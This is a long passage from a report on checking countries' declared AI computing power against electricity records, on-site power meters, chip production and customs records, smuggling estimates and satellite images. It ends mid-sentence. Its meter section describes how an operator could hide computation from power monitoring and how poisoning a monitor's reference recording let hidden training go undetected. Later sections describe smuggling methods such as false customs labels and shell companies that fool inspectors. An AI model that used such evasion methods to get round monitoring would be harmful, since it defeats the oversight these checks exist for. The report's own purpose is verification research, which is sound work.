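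Grid records miss electricity generated on site. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to supply data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, where developers face long waits for grid connections. Stargate Abilene planned to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later, so grid readings would at first have understated its electricity use. But the generators and the large gas supply they need are also evidence of a site's electricity use. Spencer and Singh calculate that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the demand it serves, so the example site would need 246 to 321 megawatts of generators.

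| Record | Who holds it | Can a foreign party get it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National and regional consumption | Energy ministries and statistical agencies | Usually, but it comes from the government under examination |
| Load at the site's substation | The utility or grid company | Only by agreement or espionage |
| Connection requests | Grid operators | Partly in the United States, less certain elsewhere |
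| Generator permits | Local and environmental authorities | Often online in the United States, less certain elsewhere |
| On-site generation and fuel | The operator and its gas supplier | Satellites can see the plant but not its output |

Chinese data centers rely mainly on the grid, according to Rystad Energy, so the grid companies' records should cover nearly all of them. However, outsiders cannot read those records. American records are more open, but they will leave out more electricity as more data centers generate their own power on site.

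### Disagreement among national estimates

A verifier might hope to start from a reliable figure for all the data centers in a country, but published estimates disagree widely. For the world as a whole, estimates for 2020 ranged from 196 to 1,200 TWh, according to HEP Journals' *Inconsistent Data Center Energy Estimates Spur New Statistical Governance Framework* (2026). These are some of the estimates for the United States and China:

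| Country and year | Estimate (TWh) | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2022 | about 200 | IEA in 2024 |
| United States, 2023 | 176 | Berkeley Lab |
| United States, 2023 | 154 | IEA in 2026 |
| China, 2020 | about 200 | State Grid Energy Research Institute |
| China, 2024 | about 50 | Official category "internet data services" |
| China, 2024 | 102 | IEA in 2026 |
| China, 2024 | 140 | S&P Global |

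The IEA's older American figure and the Chinese institute's figure come from the IEA's *Electricity 2024*, which the blog barnoldlaw (2024) quotes. The 176 TWh figure is from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. S&P Global's estimate appears in Global Neighbours' *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid*.

Even for the United States, the IEA's and Berkeley Lab's estimates of data center electricity use in 2023 differ by 22 TWh, enough to run 1.9 million H100s for a year under the example's assumptions. The gap is surprising because the IEA adapted its method from Berkeley Lab's. Both work from server sales rather than meter readings. They estimate how many of the servers sold are still in use, then multiply by power, utilization and PUE, so small differences in these inputs can add up to a large difference in the total.

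Guidi and colleagues started from buildings instead. They listed 403 very large American data centers with an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts and multiplied by the hours in a year and by an assumed utilization:

403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.48 = 68 TWh

403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.70 = 99 TWh

Both lines use the same list of sites, so the whole difference between them comes from one assumption. The IEA's figures imply that data centers of this kind used about 120 TWh in 2024. The shortfall against that figure could mean that the list is incomplete, the IEA's estimate is too high, or both.

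Estimates for China diverge more, largely because they count different things. The official category covers an industry, so it probably excludes data centers that banks, manufacturers and government offices run for their own use. The IEA includes these. Some older figures may have covered more. In 2024 the IEA forecast that Chinese data centers would use about 300 TWh in 2026, and it named 5G mobile networks as a cause of the growth. Its 2026 report explicitly excludes mobile networks and puts consumption in 2025 at 117 TWh. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects 774 TWh by 2030, nearly four times the current level, according to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026). That implies about 200 TWh today, well above the IEA's figure.

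The IEA's figure for China also depends heavily on American data. Spencer and Singh take the lifetime, power use and utilization of servers from estimates for the United States, then divide the world's equipment among regions using market data. Their utilization rates for 2025 are almost the same, 48 percent for China and 50 percent for the United States. This similarity follows from the method and is not evidence that Chinese data centers are equally busy. If reports of widespread idle capacity in China are right, the IEA's figure may be too high.

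A verifier also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The IEA's electricity estimate is based on server shipments. If it agreed with an estimate of China's AI compute based on chip sales, that would prove little, because both start from similar sales data. Meter readings would be an independent check, but among the Chinese figures only the official category seems likely to come from them.

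Even an exact total for data center electricity use would not give the amount of AI compute, since most data centers also run ordinary software. Epoch AI estimated that American AI data centers use about 1 percent of the country's power, while the IEA's 2025 figure for all American data centers is about 5 percent.

### Meters inside a data center

A government could also let a verifier install meters at a declared site. A meter on the power supply is physically separate from the chips, so the operator cannot change its readings with software. The meter measures electricity accurately, but the verifier still has to estimate how much computing the electricity was used for.

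Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a perfect meter could miss. They model a chip's power as follows:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy per operation is not fixed. It depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies, all of which the operator controls. The meter shows only the sum, so a small number of expensive operations can look the same as a large number of cheap ones. If the operator truthfully reports some work and hides the rest, the limit that energy puts on the hidden work is:

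hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

More declared work therefore lets an operator hide more, but the hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and his co-authors express the hidden work as a share of the most work that the machine could do in the declared number format. Using measurements from Nvidia A100s, they calculated an upper limit of 116 percent in the worst case. The share can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster format. A real operator might not reach that limit, but the researchers also found a way of running the chips that hid at least 41 percent. A power meter alone is thus a weak check on total operations. The limit fell to 5.9 percent under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting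 the verifier run the declared work again and measure its energy use.

A verifier could also check whether the electrical signal looks like the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be feasible, especially if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November. He clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, answered requests with an existing model, or trained a model. The declaration allowed idling and answering requests but not training.

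Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and fitted a statistical model to those from permitted work only. The model scored how unusual each new window was. Kimpson used separate recordings of permitted work to set the threshold above which the monitor flagged a window, and three flagged windows out of five set off an alarm. The method needs no examples of forbidden training, which helps because a verifier cannot foresee every disguise. In an earlier study, a detector trained on labeled examples caught only 43 percent of instances of one disguise that was missing from those examples.

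The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results depend on an honest reference recording. An accidental gap is easy to notice: when Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle. Deliberate corruption is more dangerous because if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can come to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. In one test, mixing 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of threshold recordings made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. It still detected ordinary training,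 so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job would have thought that it worked. Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors who compare warheads with a template must first establish that the template is genuine.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran software unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, so inspectors would have to find out what caused each alarm. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The false alarm rate per chip is uncertain, because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour answering requests.

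The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. A commercial data center runs many models under changing loads, and the reference would have to cover every kind of declared work. It would also need recordings from several days, because with a reference from a single session, the detector wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors would have to supervise these recordings inside the data center, so the method requires access that a government can refuse.

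## Chip production and trade records as a check on declared compute

An outsider who knows roughly how many AI chips a country bought and made can estimate how many it should have, then compare that estimate with the government's declaration. Production and trade records are useful for this because a few companies make almost all AI chips, and most chips cross at least one border before they are installed. Even a government that refuses to let inspectors put sensors in its data centers cannot easily stop foreign manufacturers from keeping sales records.

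### The material balance

The calculation is a material balance:

expected closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

The balance covers a fixed period, such as a year. Retirements are chips that broke or that their owners scrapped. Transfers of chips within the country cancel out, so the balance can test a national total but not a list of sites.

Nuclear inspectors have used this method for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides nuclear plants into zones, and operators measure the uranium and plutonium that enter and leave each one. At the end of the period they also measure what is there, and inspectors check their work. The difference between the two results is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

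MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely exactly zero, even when nobody has stolen anything, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes or ends up in waste. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard error, the typical size of the gap that measurement errors alone would produce. This error grows with the size of the plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error is about 80 kilograms. The IAEA considers 8 kilograms roughly enough for a bomb, so it also relies on cameras and seals.

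For AI compute, the declaration takes the place of the measured closing stock, and the outsider has to estimate everything else. Here is an invented country, in thousands of H100e:

| Item | Estimate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 1,000 | 100 |
| Production | + 400 | 60 |
| Imports | + 300 | 45 |
| Exports | − 50 | 10 |
| Retirements | − 150 | 40 |
| Expected closing stock | 1,500 | 132 |

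The errors add up even for the items that the balance subtracts. If they are independent of each other, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(100² + 60² + 45² + 10² + 40²) ≈ 132

Suppose the government declares 1,300,000 H100e, which is 200,000, or 1.5 standard errors, below the estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest government would fall at least that far short about 6 percent of the time, so the gap is a reason to ask questions but weak evidence of cheating. A shortfall of two standard errors would be about 263,000 H100e.

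Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the opening stock. If inspectors had counted the chips at the start and reduced that error from 100 to 20, the total error would fall to 88, and the same shortfall would be 2.3 standard errors. A careful count at the start of an agreement would reduce the error in every later balance.

The assumption of independent errors is optimistic. An outsider might estimate the opening stock, production and imports from company revenues, using the same guess for the chip price. If the guess is too low, all three estimates will be too high. In the worst case, their errors add up to 205 and the total error rises to 209. The shortfall of 200 would then be smaller than one standard error.

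Chip retirements should have little effect on estimates of total computing power while the industry is growing quickly. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years, and estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold in a quarter four years ago would have less than 3 percent of the computing power of those sold this quarter, so scrapping them would change the total very little.

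### Counting chips from the makers' accounts

For the production and import figures, an outsider can start from estimates of chip sales. For Nvidia, Epoch AI works backwards from revenue:

chips of one type = revenue from computing hardware × that type's share / average price

Nvidia reports the revenue figure every quarter. It was $102.3 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, including a little software and cloud revenue. Each chip generation's share of sales comes mostly from what managers tell investors, for example that Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of one quarter's sales. Prices are the least reliable input, and they come from news reports and analysts. For 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or its successor, the H200, so a billion dollars of revenue could mean 31,000 to 40,000 chips.

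Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million Blackwells, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. If each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents, the model's total is about 7 percent below Huang's. This is a good result, but the Hopper figure is not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI took Huang's disclosure into account when it set the price range.

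The method for other companies depends on what they publish. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of what the chips cost to make. The Chinese designer Cambricon stated in its 2025 annual report how many units it had produced and sold. For Huawei, Epoch AI has to combine outside analysts' estimates.

A verifier could also count from the other end of the supply chain. Epoch AI tracks three inputs that the leading designers need: advanced wafers from TSMC, the TSMC packaging process that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor. Whichever runs out first limits the number of chips:

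chips made ≤ the lowest number that the wafers, the packaging or the memory would allow

A foreign supplier's production records can put an upper limit on estimates of how many chips a country assembles at home. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million processor dies that ended up with Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about 75 percent of the chips survive packaging, so the dies would yield between 750,000 and 1.125 million chips.

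Because so few companies supply these inputs, a verifier with access to the records of TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia could replace most of the guesswork about prices with real counts. Tracking the chips after the first sale is harder. Grunewald and Fist drafted an American rule under which owners would notify the Commerce Department whenever more than 100 controlled chips changed owner or location abroad within three months. Each notice would list the chips' serial numbers and the new owner's address. Smugglers would not file these notices, but a verifier could see who last reported each missing chip.

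For now, estimates of where chips end up are much rougher than estimates of how many exist. Epoch AI cannot fully divide up the large "Other" category in its breakdown by owner. Its breakdown by country, launched in October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

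### Comparing two countries' customs records

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear in the customs records of both. Economists call the paired records mirror statistics, and a gap between them can reveal false reporting by one side.

In a well-known application, Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared the exports to China that Hong Kong recorded in 1998 with the imports from Hong Kong that China recorded. They did this for 1,663 products and related the gap to the tax that China charged on each product, counting both tariffs and value-added tax:

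log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China) = α + β × tax rate + error

The estimated β was 2.93, so the gap widened by about 3 percent for every additional percentage point of tax. For products whose imports were fully exempt from tariffs, a higher tax rate had no effect on the gap. This pattern would be hard to explain by clerical error.

The average gap was much less informative. It was negative, meaning China recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports. Hong Kong also passed on goods from other places, worth more than five times its own exports to China in the sample, and Chinese customs apparently counted some of these goods as coming from Hong Kong. But the same tax applied whatever the origin, so nobody had a reason to misstate the origin of highly taxed goods in particular. The errors therefore distorted the size of the gap without creating a relationship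 between the gap and the tax. In his study of autocracies, Martinez also looked at how misreporting varied with the incentive to misreport.

Importers also described goods as similar products with lower taxes. In 1996, tax rates within narrow categories of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap between reported exports and imports was 64 percent larger for the most heavily taxed items than for the least taxed. China made the rates uniform in 1997, and that difference shrank to about 3 percent.

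**AI servers from Malaysia.** Epoch AI's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) applies the method to AI chips. It found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy around 91,000 H100s at about $35,000 each, including each chip's share of the server, or perhaps half as many at smugglers' prices.

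Tariffs give importers a reason to lie, whereas American export controls give exporters one. Chinese buyers have had little reason to hide the servers, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so the Chinese records may have been the accurate ones. That might change under an agreement that limited China's compute, because Beijing would then have its own reason to leave the servers out. If both countries omitted them, the gap between their records would disappear.

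**Product codes.** Customs offices sort goods by numerical codes, and no code covers only AI chips. Nvidia puts its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerator cards under 8473.30, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware, which warns that the codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade data service OEC, uses two other codes. World imports under its code for chips were $304 billion in 2023, about eight times Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware, so most of that trade must have been in other goods. Dividing value by quantity can help, because a server with eight AI chips may cost $280,000 and a laptop a few hundred dollars.

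False labels are a bigger problem, because if a smuggler uses the same false label at both ends, the two countries' records agree and mirror statistics show no discrepancy. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at the airport seized 72 AI servers that the sender had declared as "computer components". In October they intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers labeled as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Grunewald and Fist mention shipments labeled as tea or toys.

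Countries usually value exports as they leave and imports as they arrive, with freight and insurance included, so even accurate records of the same trade differ by a few percent or more. This difference can be a problem for goods like cement or timber, but it hardly matters for AI servers, which are very valuable for their weight. Even adding 10 percent for shipping would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion only to $0.66 billion.

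Goods shipped through a trading hub can appear in trade records under the wrong origin or destination, and some traders use hubs for that reason. *Offshoring Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2005) found that exporters sent a larger share of their China-bound goods through Hong Kong when Chinese tariffs were higher, although the detour brought no legal tax advantage.

Chips can also stay at a hub for months. In January 2026, the United States began allowing H200 sales to China case by case, possibly up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). But Beijing has not approved large-scale imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026). An H200 is as fast as an H100, so including or excluding the chips in Hong Kong could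 change a Chinese declaration by about 600,000 H100e.

**Billing addresses.** Company accounts may record a sale in the country that receives the invoice. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 by billing address, but Nvidia has said that customers use Singapore to centralize their invoices and that less than 2 percent of its revenue came from goods shipped there. Grunewald and Fist cite the 18 percent and suggest that many of those chips went to China, because Singapore and its neighbors could hardly have needed so many. The billing figure is weak evidence of smuggling, however, and a verifier who entered it as imports would greatly overstate Singapore's stock of chips.

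### What studies of smuggling have found

Smuggled chips may be missing from every official record, so researchers have tried to estimate their number from court cases, news reports and online advertisements.

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. That is a median, and their range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and collects the results. Their main scenario has many small vendors:

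smuggled chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor per month × 12

The estimate assumes 38 to 150 vendors, because journalists and the researchers had each found about 70 sellers advertising online. It also assumes that each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, based on reported orders. Values near the geometric middle of each range, 75 vendors and 130 chips, give 117,000 chips a year, which is close to the estimate's median. The two lowest values give fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and the two highest give 1.8 million.

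In a second scenario, one to ten cloud companies act as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending at least 40 percent of them to China. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that only the first scenario mattered, a 20 percent chance that both did, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong. They acknowledge that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties, so the estimate may be too high.

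The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), is higher still, with a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025 and a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI compute in China. The estimate combines two counts of the same flow, one where chips leave the legal supply chain and one where they go on sale in China.

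The first count starts with cases that prosecutors or journalists have described, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that these cases cover only about a quarter of all diverted chips, though the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. It then adjusts for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and gets a median of 530,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the starting figure. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but they state in the indictment only that $510 million of them reached China.

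The other large case applies a material balance to a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centers, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 might be in China, in storage, or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

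The second count multiplies vendors by sales, as Grunewald and Fist did, and even takes several of their ranges. Its median is 700,000. Three published estimates are broadly similar:

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grunewald and Fist, converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Zakaria, for the newsletter ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
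| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The similarity of these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not independent. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of their model, so an error in Grunewald and Fist's ranges would affect all three estimates. Epoch AI's two counts also share some cases and news reports. Epoch AI averaged their simulated results, which narrows the interval, but if both counts are wrong in the same direction, the true range is wider.

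Researchers who count only documented chips find far fewer. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, September 2026), a report from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identifies 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, enough for several hundred chips. Kondi also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* explains that buyers often include the chips in large orders for many other products. One state institute bought four A100s for a communications platform.

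Kondi writes that these findings almost certainly understate the true volume. They prove that restricted chips reach China, but they don't establish whether the total is 100,000 or a million. The larger estimates depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

Smugglers have also deceived inspectors. In a case that Grunewald and Fist retell, a Chinese company ordered 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker set up a shell company and rented data center space so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips installed. Some weeks later, the chips went to China. Nuclear inspectors use seals to guard against this, and a verifier of AI compute would need seals, repeated visits or a way to locate chips remotely. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, examines how well remote methods could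 work and what they would cost.

Smuggling can even make an honest declaration look false. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. If the median smuggling estimate is right, the real total was nearly 1.9 million. A government that declared all of it would report over 50 percent more than an outsider would calculate from official records, and might seem to be exaggerating. If it left out every smuggled chip, its declaration would match the outsider's calculation.

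### Chips made in China and compute rented abroad

Mirror statistics cannot cover chips that never cross a border, so for Chinese-made chips the balance depends partly on what domestic companies publish. Cambricon's annual report is useful today, but Beijing could stop the company from disclosing unit numbers if an agreement made them sensitive.

Records of imported parts remain a partial check on declared compute. According to Epoch AI, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. As long as Chinese chips need that memory, verifiers can use foreign memory makers' records to estimate the maximum number of chips China could have made. Stockpiles make it harder to tell when the chips were made, since a company can import parts in one year and assemble them in another.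 The check will also become less useful as Chinese memory production grows.

China's chip balance also excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those chips sit in Malaysia or the United States and count toward that country's balance, so China's balance can be correct even though its companies have access to much more compute. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built AI models on Nvidia servers there and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized by Fortune (2025). Customs records would show no change in China's stock of chips.

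Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese customers rent from them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates an upper limit. It takes the roughly 20 million H100e of American-designed chips sold from 2022 through 2025 and subtracts chips that went to China, chips owned by companies without a cloud business, and capacity reserved by American AI developers, which leaves about 9 million H100e. That is almost five times China's estimated stock, but customers from the rest of the world compete for the same machines, so the Chinese share must be far smaller. A better figure would require the cloud companies' customer lists, which might name only shell companies.

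A new American rule may produce some of the missing records. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued license requirements for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule's title, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, suggests that the department wants to control rented compute as well as smuggled chips. Companies that apply for licenses will presumably have to say where the chips are going and who will use them. The United States would then know more about Chinese companies' use of foreign compute than any other government except perhaps China's. It could check a Chinese declaration against these records, but China would have to trust the American account of what they contain.

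## Satellite imagery of data centers

Satellite images show individual data centers, while sales and customs records show roughly how many chips have entered a country but not which buildings they went to. Epoch AI combines these images with permits and company statements to estimate the power and compute of 96 large AI data centers. It publishes its method, so a verifier could apply the same steps to the sites a government declares.

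### Finding the sites

Epoch AI learns of most data centers from company announcements, news stories, social media or other people's databases, and then looks for them on a map. Its researchers learned of new Amazon data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times*, for example. After reading that some were in Madison County, they scanned the county on Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. The researchers have also found sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a nearby Ohio business park.

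Guidi and colleagues also started with text, taking addresses from vendors' records to list very large American data centers. They then used aerial and satellite images to check that each address fell on a building that could plausibly be a data center. They warn that an address may belong to a different building on the same campus, and that an image may be older than the data center.

Finding sites from images alone is much harder. A trained imagery analyst who helped build Epoch AI's database wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that it may not be feasible even for very large data centers, because their buildings can look too generic.

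Software may help identify data centers in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample, about the size needed for 10,000 H100e. It missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. But searching a country also requires very few false alarms. If a classifier examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have to rule out 10,000 buildings, even before allowing for deliberate concealment.

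Cost also limits searches, at least for private groups. The cheapest commercial images cost about $15 per square kilometer, so photographing all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost roughly $144 million. A declaration that lists addresses makes most of this search unnecessary, so images are far more useful for checking declared sites than for finding undeclared ones.

### What the images show

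Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling equipment.** AI chips produce so much heat that most sites have cooling units on the roof or around the building. They usually look like rectangular boxes with fans on top.
- **Backup generators.** These are mostly diesel engines in long containers, which stand in a row along the building. They have no large fans, but their exhaust stacks may be visible.
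- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually a gray slab covered with electrical equipment and cables.

A warehouse may be as big as a data center and have the same pale, flat roof, but it will have trucks and loading bays along its sides. The visible features of data centers also vary between countries. Substations in China are often inside a rectangular building, with only the cables visible, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that operators in hot places such as the United Arab Emirates may also put substations indoors. Water-cooled chillers are generally indoors in every country, but the cooling towers they need are outside.

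The detail an analyst can see depends on pixel size. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with pixels 10 meters across, which is enough to see when builders clear land, lay foundations and finish a roof. A large cooling fan, about 5.5 meters across, is smaller than one of these pixels. In a commercial image with 30-centimeter pixels, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide, and an analyst can count the fans on each unit. Images with 50-centimeter pixels are usually good enough to identify the main equipment, but not the small fans on air-cooled chillers.

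Google Earth offers sharp images for free, but users cannot choose the date. A new high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, monthly images of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $1.2 million a year, which a government could easily afford. Clouds can delay an image, especially in rainy regions.

Repeated images can expose false claims about construction. The Emirati company Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed soil. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel structures seem to have been still nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may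 have meant something else by "steel structures". However, the company also pushed back its schedule. In October 2024 it planned to finish within 15 months, but it later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. A government that based its declaration on such announcements would overstate its compute even if every building it listed existed.

Analysts have also used satellite imagery to check on American companies. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites an April 2026 *Financial Times* report that major projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their deadlines by more than three months. The estimate came from SynMax, which analyzes satellite images. The companies denied being behind schedule.

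It is harder to tell from ordinary images when a finished building starts operating. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the opening of the first building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, to April 8, 2024, because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five. This date is an inference from the pace of construction. Cars in the parking lot show that staff are present, but not whether the chips are running.

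Long construction times give outsiders some warning. Builders began clearing land in Omaha in November 2021, more than two years before the first building opened. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of one to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of capacity. The one-year figure is xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Analysts who checked a region only once a year could miss most of the work on a site built that fast.

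### From cooling equipment to power

A data center's cooling equipment has to be large enough for the heat that the site gives off, so its size is a clue to the site's power. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about power. Its model has three steps:

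total cooling capacity = capacity per cooling unit × number of units

IT power = total cooling capacity / cooling overhead

total site power = IT power × peak PUE

Analysts can count the cooling units in a satellite image. To estimate each unit's cooling capacity, Epoch AI fitted regressions to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. Separate models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers relate capacity to visible features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space.

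The cooling overhead is slightly above one because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE, the PUE at full capacity, is a little higher than the average PUE because cooling takes more electricity on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

One building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives each tower a capacity of about 30 megawatts, for a total of 210.5. A permit document states the towers' capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts:

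144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent. This is strong evidence that the model can estimate the rated capacity of cooling towers from their fans, but it doesn't show that the model can estimate the power of the chips inside. Total cooling capacity should lie between the IT power and the total site power, so at a peak PUE of 1.2, the 210.5 megawatts would imply an IT power of at least 175 megawatts. Yet Epoch AI lists 79 megawatts for each building at the site. Google may have installed spare towers, or larger ones than it needs on most days. If 79 megawatts is right, an outsider who applied the formula mechanically would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of at least 2.2.

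### From power to chips

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they show little about the number, type or power consumption of the chips. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images cannot show the chips, but considers them good enough for broad estimates of capacity. These estimates, like those based on electricity records, depend heavily on the type of chip.

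If analysts know the type, they can run the conversion from chips to electricity backwards:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead is the ratio of a whole server's power to the power of its AI chips alone. Including both overheads, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so 79 megawatts of IT power would support about 54,000 H100s. For other chips, analysts then convert the number of chips to H100 equivalents (H100e).

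In most cases Epoch AI does not know the type of chip. It infers the type from the owner and the opening date, using estimates of which chips each company was buying and assuming that they go into service one quarter after their sale. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mixture of two recent generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. For Omaha, this gives very different amounts of compute in buildings with the same power:

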